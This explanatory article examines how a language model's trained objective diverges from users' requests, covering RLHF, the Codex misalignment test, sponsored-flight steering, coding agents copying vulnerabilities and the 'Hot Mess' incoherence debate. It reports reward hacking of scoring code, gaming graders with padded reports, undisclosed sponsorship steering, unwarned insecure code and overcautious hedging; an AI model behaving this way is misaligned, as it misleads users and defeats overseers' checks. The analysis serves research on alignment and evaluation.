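# The gap between a model's task objective and the user's request, and why it makes outputs hard to predict and audit

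## What is a task objective, and how can it differ from the request?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train it by running it on a very large number of examples, scoring what it produces, and adjusting its internal numbers to raise the score. Users then type what they want in ordinary language. Many models now work as agents, which can open files, run programs and take other steps on a computer before they answer. Developers decide how to score outputs long before a given user types anything, and the score usually measures something other than whether that user got what they asked for.

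Suppose a user asks an agent to review forty files of source code for security flaws. The *request* is the instruction as the user worded it. The *intent* is what the user wants, including what the request leaves unsaid. This user presumably wants the agent to read every file, put the serious flaws first, and mention any file it could not open. The *training objective* is the score that training raised. If the developer trained this agent on thousands of earlier reviews, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) read each report and marked it acceptable or not, the training objective is that mark. The *task objective* is what the agent's behaviour on the job is directed at. Nobody wrote it down, so we have to infer it from how the behaviour changes when conditions change.

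One can question whether a program has an objective at all. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, an early DeepMind paper, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) thought it unclear whether the systems of the day had anything like intent. They also saw no use in asking a system what it was trying to do, since one would not know whether to trust the answer. They instead took the "intentional stance", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which means treating a system as pursuing an objective whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether or not any physical part of it corresponds to that objective. In this sense, saying that the reviewing agent has a task objective is only a prediction about what its report will look like when, for example, the files get longer or the grader gets stricter.

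### What training scores

Training usually begins with predicting the next word. The developer takes text from the web, cuts it off at some point, and has the model assign a probability to every word that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. This is about 0.7 if the model gave that word a 50% probability, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. If someone on a web page asks for a code review, the page might continue with a review, a second request, or an argument about the fee. The model scores well if it gave a high probability to the text that follows, whether or not that text is a review.

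Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known early statement of this mismatch in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They wrote that predicting the next word of a web page "is different from the objective 'follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely'". When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, for example, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts. When given a short program and asked the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options but no answer. Both outputs are sensible continuations of a page of exercises. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the mismatch, and GPT-3 did answer the programming question about half the time.

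Code models also started with next-word prediction. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained OpenAI's Codex on public code from 54 million repositories. This training rewarded resemblance to that code, good or bad, but they then measured Codex by whether its programs passed tests. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, call next-word prediction "predictive rather than normative", meaning that it teaches a model which text is likely but not which behaviour suits the occasion.

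Ouyang and colleagues tried a three-step remedy based on reinforcement learning from human approval. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that received high rewards.

1. A team of about forty contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set held some 13,000 prompts.
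2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores stands for the log-odds that a contractor would prefer the first. A lead of two points means roughly an 88% chance.
3. Reinforcement learning then raised the reward model's score, less a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

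This procedure scores answers using a program's estimate of which one a contractor would rank higher. The contractors tried to work out what each user meant, but they had not written most of the prompts and could not see where the answers would be used. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor's reading might differ from what the user intended. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The method still worked very well for its time, and people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

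A user asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The user wanted to know what would happen to the pumpkin, but the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Its developers suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame. They had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, so the contractors may have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model would have learned that preference.

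The third kind of training replaces the judge with a program, for tasks that a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, lists the typical checks as whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one and whether code passes its tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a full recipe. The first model, R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct final answer or for code that passed a set of test cases, and a second, equally weighted, for placing its reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward constrained the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on a well-known mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models at this stage because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in a way the developer did not intend.

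An automatic check comes closest of the three to scoring the request. If a user wants only the answer to an equation, a program that compares answers measures nearly the right thing. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a solution can pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers also have trouble when a model gives the right quantity in different units, so correct work can go unrewarded. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) explains that checks usually ignore the individual steps and count a solution as correct if its final answer is, because nobody has a reliable way to grade the steps.

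The forty-file review is poorly suited to this kind of training. A program can check whether a report mentions ten flaws that the developer planted, but it is much harder to write a program that checks whether the agent read the other thirty files carefully and found no flaws because there were none. For such work, developers rely instead on graders who judge the report.

Most models that people use have been through more than one kind of training, so they have several training objectives. DeepSeek's final R1 model, for example, started from a next-word predictor and then went through reinforcement learning on a sum of rewards. These came from rule-based checks for mathematics and code, a reward model for general questions, and a bonus for reasoning in a single language, which DeepSeek kept although it slightly lowered performance. The measure of human approval was partly indirect, because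 the helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary that the user would see.

### From the score to the behaviour

Kenton and colleagues used a phrase from Kerr's 1975 work on organisations to describe the basic problem: "rewarding A, while hoping for B". In their account, a designer has an ideal specification in mind but implements a different one, usually because the ideal is hard to measure. The designer then scores a *proxy*, something measurable that usually goes with the desired result. The grader's mark on a security review is a proxy for a thorough review.

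The task objective can also differ from the score used in training. Training keeps whatever behaviour scored well on the training examples, and many different behaviours may have scored equally well. Kenton and colleagues cite work on this problem, called underspecification, in which models that do equally well on familiar data can differ sharply on unfamiliar data. So an agent trained to get higher marks from a grader may not have those marks as its task objective. If careful reading was the surest way to a good mark, for example, its objective may be to read carefully.

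Training can generalise in ways that help the user. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and very little was code, yet the model often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs, which contractors had not scored in quantity. Developers also worry that training can generalise in ways that harm the user. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a rule always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. They fear that a model that learns to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. This is a conjecture about how training generalises, made by people who train models, and they also concede that Claude's behaviour may not match their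 intentions.

### Instructions the user does not see

A model can depart from the user's request because it is also following instructions from an operator, a company that builds a product on the model. This has little to do with any flaw in training, since developers intend models to take these instructions seriously. Operators put them in a system prompt, which comes before the user's words and which the user normally never sees. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which OpenAI, developers and users can all give instructions, and instructions from a higher authority win when they conflict. Askell and Carlsmith likewise describe helpfulness as giving due weight to Anthropic, operators and users, and distinguish it from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues had already pointed out that a business might want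 a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, while those people might not want that.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt encouraged the models to recommend certain sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, the rate ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

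In a second experiment, the user named the airline they wanted, but the models often brought up a sponsored rival anyway. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in those replies, but on average the models didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they mentioned the rival.

The operator's influence over the model seems fairly weak, at least in this setting. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment on ten open models and two of OpenAI's. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations in the ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. However, a user who doesn't know there is a sponsor has little reason to ask for such a table.

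### When the two aims part

In the example of the forty files, two possible task objectives for the agent are "review the files" and "produce a report that the grader accepts". These often lead to the same report. When they lead to different reports, we call it a *divergent case*. What a divergent case looks like depends on what the grader can see and tends to mark down. The cases below are invented, but none of them is unusual.

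| Situation | "Review the files" calls for | "Produce an accepted report" calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The files are short, and the grader knows where the flaws are | Reading all forty and listing the flaws | The same |
| The last fifteen files are very long, and the grader sees only the report | Reading them, or stating that they remain unread | Forty entries in the same confident style |
| One file will not open, and the grader marks down incomplete reports | Saying so | Passing over it |
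| The files contain no flaws, and the grader distrusts empty reports | A short report that finds nothing | A few minor findings |

In the first row, either objective would produce a perfect report, so a perfect report gives no reason to favour one over the other. A developer who tested the agent only on short files with known flaws could collect a thousand perfect reports and still not know which objective it has. The second row is worse for the user, because forty entries based on forty files may read much like forty entries based on twenty-five files. Rewards for the appearance of good work are one reason for this similarity.

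The user now has two difficulties, which call for different evidence. The first is predicting what the agent will do next. Suppose its first three reports were good, and its next job is to report on four hundred files in an unusual programming language. Whether its work stays good depends on which objective it was pursuing, since objectives that led to similar reports on the earlier, short files may lead to different ones on these.

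The other difficulty is auditing what the agent has already done, including whether it read files twenty-six to forty and what its behaviour was directed at when it wrote those entries. A log of every file the agent opened would answer much of this but would barely help predict what it will do on the next job. In other cases, prediction is easier than auditing. The 83% figure for Grok 4.1 Fast predicts fairly well what a hundred travellers in Wu and colleagues' set-up would hear, but one traveller can't tell from it whether sponsorship decided the recommendation they received. Audits of many outputs can also go wrong. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the model that judged the replies could also read the private reasoning behind them, and it counted the sponsorship as disclosed because the word "sponsoring" appeared there. This produced a concealment rate of 3%, compared with about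 96% in the original study.

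## Is it a wrong objective or just a mistake?

Suppose the agent reviewing forty files misses a serious flaw in file thirty. It may be unable to spot flaws of that kind, or it may have written the entry without looking closely because its grader never checked such things, even though it could have spotted the flaw. The report reads the same either way. In an appendix to the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues proposed a test to tell the two cases apart.

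### The Codex test

They began with an informal definition, on which a model is aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. Like Kenton and colleagues, they doubted that the word "intends" clearly applied to such models, so they looked for conditions they could measure. On their proposal, a model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is both:

- able to output A, and
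- able to distinguish situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

They offered these only as sufficient conditions, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned in a way nobody has shown.

A model counts as able to do a task, even if it doesn't do it when asked, if a developer can get it to do so by rewording the prompt, training it a little more, altering its internals, or using any other method that draws on an ability it already has. Developers can also show that a model has an ability by showing that it succeeds at another task that requires it. For example, an agent that reliably repairs a certain kind of flaw must be able to find it.

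To apply this to file thirty, the user could give the agent that file alone. If the agent then finds the flaw, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that it could have found it before, because one file is easier to review than forty. The user could also ask separately for a quick skim and a full review. If the work differs, the agent can tell the two requests apart, and the missed flaw begins to look like misalignment.

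Chen and colleagues ran their own version on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that come with tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error, which usually lets a program run but return a wrong answer. They gave Codex models of several sizes 158 problems to solve. Some prompts showed three solved examples before the problem, either all correct or all subtly buggy, and others showed none. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs.

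Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. The gap grew with model size, and telling it to write correct code helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

Codex scored better after correct examples, which is evidence that it could have written better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little training would teach the model to detect the instruction, which is plausible, but they did not report doing that training. They thought Codex was better described as continuing the prompt with similar code than as helping the user. Bugs in public code tend to occur near other bugs, so a model that predicts this code better should reproduce them more faithfully. This would explain why the larger models had the larger gap.

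The main rival explanation is that the buggy examples may have been so unlike the training data that Codex couldn't write good code after seeing them. Its bad code would then be an ordinary mistake. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub holds plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. Their argument is reasonable, but a direct test would have been better. They could have trained Codex briefly on buggy examples followed by correct solutions and checked whether the gap closed quickly.

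These results and the trend with size are now out of date. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries and listed imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data as one of four likely causes of the decline. On several of the winning tasks, however, the trend reversed in still larger models.

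A large drop in quality is also weak evidence of a wrong objective by itself. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked models to finish half-written programs after putting a single potential bug into each. CodeGen-2B's pass rate fell from 54.9% to 3.1%. It scored 9.3% with no half-written program, so it would have done better to ignore the user's code. But the model could only add lines below the bug, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that a correct continuation may then be difficult or even impossible. Unless someone has shown that the model could produce a correct continuation, we can't tell from this test whether it had the wrong objective or just made a mistake.

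### Measuring it routinely

Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the Codex paper, proposed turning the definition into a regular measurement. Contractors would read a model's outputs and count how often it was obviously doing worse than it could. One sign would be a wrong answer to a question the model answers correctly in another context. Another would be a large improvement after a rewording that adds no information about the task, and so would not help a human. If the rewording did add information, a tester could mistake an easier task for a hidden ability. Barnes hoped developers could eventually make statements such as "fewer than 2% of outputs are obviously misaligned".

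The contractors would need a list of what the model can and cannot do. Barnes's draft list said that the largest models of the day probably couldn't get facts correct or do mental arithmetic with more than a few digits. Such a list goes out of date quickly, and contractors using an old one would excuse a newer model's mistakes as inability even when the model could easily have got the answer right.

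Barnes also expected the method to work less well on models trained against an automatic score. If a model has been trained hard on a score and still doesn't do something the score rewards, that is about the best evidence available that it can't. For such models, Barnes thought it more promising to look for cases where the score doesn't match the desired behaviour. This advice has become more relevant because developers now train most leading models partly against automatic scores.

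Some researchers use "misalignment" much more broadly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, applies it to any visible breakdown between developer and agent that the developer had to correct. This is a sensible way to measure the trouble agents cause, but it counts honest misunderstandings together with wrong objectives, so we can't use it to answer the question about file thirty.

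### Tests on newer models

Newer coding tools still reproduce faults in the code they are given. *Comment Traps* (2025) tested GitHub Copilot and Cursor with defective code that had been "commented out", or marked so that the computer skips it. The tools wrote more defective code as a result, and explicitly telling them to ignore the commented-out code reduced the defects by no more than 21.84%. *Coding in a Bubble* (2026) found that four leading models, when adapting existing code to a new setting, often overlooked bugs caused by the change and copied them into their output. The paper attributes this to weak reasoning about context, which would make it a mistake. The symptom is much like the one in Codex, so telling a mistake from a wrong objective requires evidence about what the model is able to do.

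*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports such evidence for five leading agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where there had once been a known security flaw, then asked each agent to write the missing code from a short description. Each task came in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure and one where it was mostly insecure. The researchers then tested the result with an input known to trigger the original flaw.

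All five agents wrote secure code less often in the insecure project, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the most, from 91% secure to 42%.

Under Barnes's restriction, the 91% is weak evidence that the agent could write secure code, because the secure project contained examples of the needed check, which would have helped a human programmer too. The result with a general reminder to follow good security practice is better evidence, since the reminder doesn't identify the particular flaw. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in the insecure project 68% of the time, up from 42%, so it had some ability that it wasn't using without the reminder.

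Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written. The agents named the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. They had rarely mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The agents were also asked why they had written the code that way. In about three-quarters of cases, their answer was that they were following similar code elsewhere in the project.

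The agents also responded to what the user seemed to want. Telling them to follow the project's style widened the gap between the secure and insecure projects, and warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed it. So a fair share of these failures seem to meet both parts of the Codex test. I wouldn't claim more than that, because finding a flaw when someone asks about bugs is easier than avoiding it while writing code.

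The agents might have been matching the general quality of the code around them, as Chen and colleagues suspected of Codex, or treating the project as a guide to how things are done there. A second experiment by Sun and colleagues helps to decide between these explanations. They asked agents to write new web applications next to existing ones with kinds of flaws that couldn't arise in the new task. If the agents were matching general quality, they should have written worse code here too, but the effects were small and inconsistent. The agents therefore seem to have been following the project's patterns. Developers often want that, so the fault lies in how the agents weighed consistency against security, both of which the user wanted.

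The case for a wrong objective is stronger when a model cheats. METR, which tests leading models, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) systems that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies and showed awareness that users did not want them. Some of the problems may have been too hard for the models, but the user would still have preferred an honest report of failure, which any of these models could have written.

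### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model's behaviour on a task may often not be directed at any objective, although the discussion so far assumes that it is. If the agent does the forty-file review twice with the same instructions, it may miss the flaw the first time and find it the second. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure how much of a model's error is inconsistent in this way. The title comes from co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 conjecture that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

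They used a standard piece of statistics. Give a model the same question many times, and suppose for simplicity that the answer is a number. Then:

average of (answer − right answer)² = (average answer − right answer)² + average of (answer − average answer)²

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the squared *bias*, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. The last term is the *variance*, which measures how much its answers scatter around that average. There is no cross term because deviations from an average sum to zero. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It ranges from 0, when every run goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the answers vary but their average is correct.

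Suppose the right answer is 1 and the model can answer only 0 or 1.

| The model answers 0 | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One time in ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If this model is wrong with probability p, its bias squared is p², its variance is p(1 − p), and its error-incoherence is 1 − p. So on a single question of this sort, a more accurate model automatically gets a higher incoherence score. Over many questions, the score depends on how the errors are spread. A model that is always right on most questions and always wrong on a few has an error-incoherence of zero.

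The two kinds of error call for different precautions. If the model always answers 0, anyone who has seen a few answers can predict the next one. Asking again or taking a majority vote doesn't help, because every run gives the same answer, so an auditor needs another source for the right answer. If the model answers 0 half the time, nobody can predict the next answer, although the failure rate over a thousand questions is easy to predict. An auditor can detect the error without knowing the right answer if two runs give different answers. But finding out why a past run went wrong is harder, since a repeat may well succeed.

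### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all now well behind the leading models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

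Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. A critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the questions themselves might still explain this, because a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while longer arguments can support more of them. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so length by itself is probably not the cause.

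Model size had mixed effects. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were quite noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance.

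Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question. As expected, the variance of an averaged answer was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change. Averaging is an easy way to reduce variance when a question has a fixed set of options, but it is much less useful once an agent has taken an action such as deleting a file.

One paper concluded that when very capable systems fail on hard tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

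RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objected to almost every step of this argument. RobertM argued that the paper's measure would rate a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance as highly incoherent, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything as perfectly coherent, so neither score is much evidence of whether a system can pursue a goal. RobertM also read most of the results on model size as showing that incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. Replying to the post, the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their summary had overstated the implications. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They stood by the link between incoherence and task length, and held that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more consistent.

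RobertM's most useful objection is that a model can have high bias because it lacks ability, so bias can't be used as a measure of a wrong objective. The small models in the imitation experiment had high bias because they were bad at the task, not because they had a different objective. A model that never learned a fact will get it wrong as consistently as one with the wrong objective.

A wrong objective can also produce scattered outputs. If an agent's task objective is a report that the grader accepts, it may invent different minor findings each time it reviews the forty files with no flaws. The error will then look random to an auditor who compares the findings, but consistent to one who records only whether each report contains false findings.

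*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* suggests looking for the cause of each inconsistent failure. A tester would first repeat the relevant instruction just before the agent's decision, in case the agent had lost track of it over a long task, and then give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. Only failures that persist after both steps would count as a problem with the agent's values. The post predicts that few will persist, but reports no experiment. If a reminder made the forty-file agent read more carefully, the cause would also be unclear, because the agent might have taken the reminder as a sign that someone would check.

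Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far behaviour departs from the training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. They believed the second part was negligible in their tasks, most of which have a known right answer, so their experiments barely test the gap between what users want and what training rewards. They expect the second part to matter more as the other errors shrink, and they conclude that work on badly chosen training objectives becomes more important.

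### Whether models have objectives

The dispute about numbers reflects a disagreement about what training produces. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't naturally pursue a goal, and that systems that do are extremely rare among all possible systems of its general type. RobertM replied, with an argument borrowed from Claude Opus 4.5, that systems producing grammatical English are just as rare, and training finds those anyway. One of the paper's authors agreed and said the point was that every such property takes work. The remaining dispute is whether models will become consistent in pursuing goals before they settle on the right ones. Several commenters thought consistency would come soon, because companies are training models to finish long tasks, which requires it. The author replied that companies reduce the total error but put little pressure on how the remaining error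 divides.

Other evidence suggests that an objective may depend on both the model and the prompt. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios and found that the amount of reward hacking-like behaviour depended heavily on the prompt's wording. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* makes the related point that language models can act as more goal-directed characters when prompted to.

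I don't think this makes talk of task objectives useless. If an objective is whatever predicts behaviour well, it only needs to hold over the cases someone wants to predict. Sun and colleagues can forecast that insecure code in a project will lead an agent to write more insecure code, without settling whether the agent wants anything. But when behaviour varies across prompts, an audit can establish less. If an auditor finds that the reviewing agent reads every file under one set of instructions, that is evidence about those instructions and similar ones, and an operator who rewrites the system prompt may need to check again.

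## Why does the gap make a model's answers hard to predict?

A user who has seen the reviewing agent do well on forty files has to guess how it will do on the next job. Most people judge by how hard the new job looks and how a person who did well on the first would do on it. This works reasonably well for predicting people, since a programmer who can find a flaw in file ten can usually find the same flaw in file thirty.

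A model's success also depends on what it was scored on in training. Two requests that need the same skill can differ in how often similar requests appeared in the training text, or in how probable the right answer is as a piece of text. The user usually can't see either difference, so the model can do much better on one request than the other for no apparent reason.

### One cipher, two success rates

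In the best-known demonstration, *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They started from the models' training objective, next-word prediction (or "autoregression"), and predicted how it would affect the models' behavior, even on tasks where probability should not matter. They expected models to do better on tasks that are common in Internet text than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text. They also expected a probable input to help, but less.

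Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "how" becomes "ipx". There are 25 possible shifts, and the same procedure undoes all of them, so a person who can decode one can decode the rest.

GPT-4 decoded some shift ciphers far better than others. Researchers enciphered 100 ordinary news sentences with each shift, told the model which shift they had used, and gave it an example. It correctly decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about half with a shift of 13, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and no more than 3% with any other shift. The three shifts it handled best are also the most common in a large sample of web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

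The test of the second prediction kept the shift at 13 and changed the sentences. One set again consisted of news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" The least probable set was made by swapping in unlikely words and then shuffling the order, which produced "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. The enciphered texts were about equally improbable in both sets, so the difference in accuracy came from how probable the answers were.

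Another test changed one word of the bridge sentence so that it ended in "owl". A shift of 13 encodes "owl" as "bjy", but GPT-4 decoded it as "own", which would have been "bja" in the cipher. It got the rest of the sentence right and replaced one letter to make a more likely word.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the letters, and the second measures how probable the answer is as text. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be 1 for "owl" and 0 for "own", and the second could make no difference. But a trained network's estimates are rarely that exact. To use invented numbers, suppose the model puts the first factor at 0.9 for "owl" and 0.05 for "own", and "own" is a thousand times likelier at the end of that sentence. The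 first factor favours "owl" by 18 to 1, but the final odds favour "own" by about 56 to 1. The researchers claim only that a system built to predict text should behave much as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

When a shift cipher uses a less familiar shift, the model decodes the letters less reliably and relies more on which text is probable. Asked to decode a sentence about a university professor encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

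The third effect was smaller. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences by shifting each letter 13 places, it got 21% of the likely sentences right and 11% of the unlikely ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. Sorting backwards is probably not harder in itself, since GPT-4 sorted numbers about as well in descending order (80%) as in ascending order (82%). The difference may instead come from how common each task is in web text, which mentions the two number orders about equally often but alphabetical order some 150 times as often as its reverse.

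### What reasoning training changed

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for answers directly, although they knew that asking for step-by-step working would raise the scores. They were comparing the difficulty of tasks and did not claim that models couldn't do them. Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

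The effect of task rarity almost disappeared with o1. When asked to form a word from the second letters of a list of words, GPT-4 was right only 3% of the time, while o1 was right 99.9% of the time. The effect came back on harder items, such as sorting a list in which every word began with the same letter.

The effect of unlikely answers was more persistent. On the cipher, o1 scored 92% on the most probable sentences and 47% on the least probable. Both scores are far better than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. o1 also tended to use more tokens (words or pieces of words) in its hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. The effect of unlikely answers is particularly hard to predict because it depends on how probable the answer is, and a user who needs the model's help doesn't have the answer yet.

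A model can still favour likely text over the correct answer when it works step by step. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode a string of random letters by shifting each letter by 3. Its reasoning was correct, but its final answer began with "ranker" instead of "rakibo".

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on nine ciphers. The models had to work out each rule from three examples. They often replaced words with synonyms, which suggests that they decoded part of the text and filled in the rest from context. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%. These drops are only suggestive evidence that the models relied on context, because noise may also make a text harder to decode in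 other ways.

The researchers had also sorted the ciphers by difficulty. The full o1 model decoded 79% of texts in the Polybius cipher, rated moderate, but only 15% of texts written backwards, rated basic. A user relying on those ratings would have expected the model to do better on the backwards texts.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) suggests that the opening word of a response can be another hidden influence on the answer. It studied smaller reasoning models that had learned from the outputs of larger ones. On questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12, they tended to answer immediately without checking. Making them reconsider, for instance by starting the response with "Okay", raised performance by up to 60%, so the models had an ability they often didn't use.

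How common something is in the training text doesn't fully explain whether a model answers correctly. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on findings from policy research and found that how often a finding had been cited had no significant effect on accuracy. Models were right only 39% of the time about a famous study of fines for parents who collect their children late from daycare. Whether the result was intuitive mattered more. Step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general, but by only about 5 when the result was counter-intuitive. People might find counter-intuitive results hard too, so human difficulty would have been a fair guide to the models' difficulty here.

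### How well people forecast

Tasks that are hard for people are often hard for models too, but this guide can fail badly in both directions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong. On the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Newer models may do much better. These results also don't show that the training objective is to blame, since the models may just process images poorly. The cipher results are better evidence about the objective because the skill stayed the same.

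In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They call this reasoning the "human generalization function". Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

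A better model can lead to worse results if users overestimate what it can do. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The same user might conclude that the second model can do all mathematics, and get wrong answers on single-variable calculus.

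To see whether this happens with real models, they trained a small language model to imitate people's forecasts and compared those forecasts with the answers of eight models. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the forecast chance of a right answer, then the score on a question is:

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The number α sets how much a wrong answer counts. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever a right answer seems more likely than not, and an α of 99 represents a user who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers then divided each model's total by the highest total it could have got with perfect forecasts.

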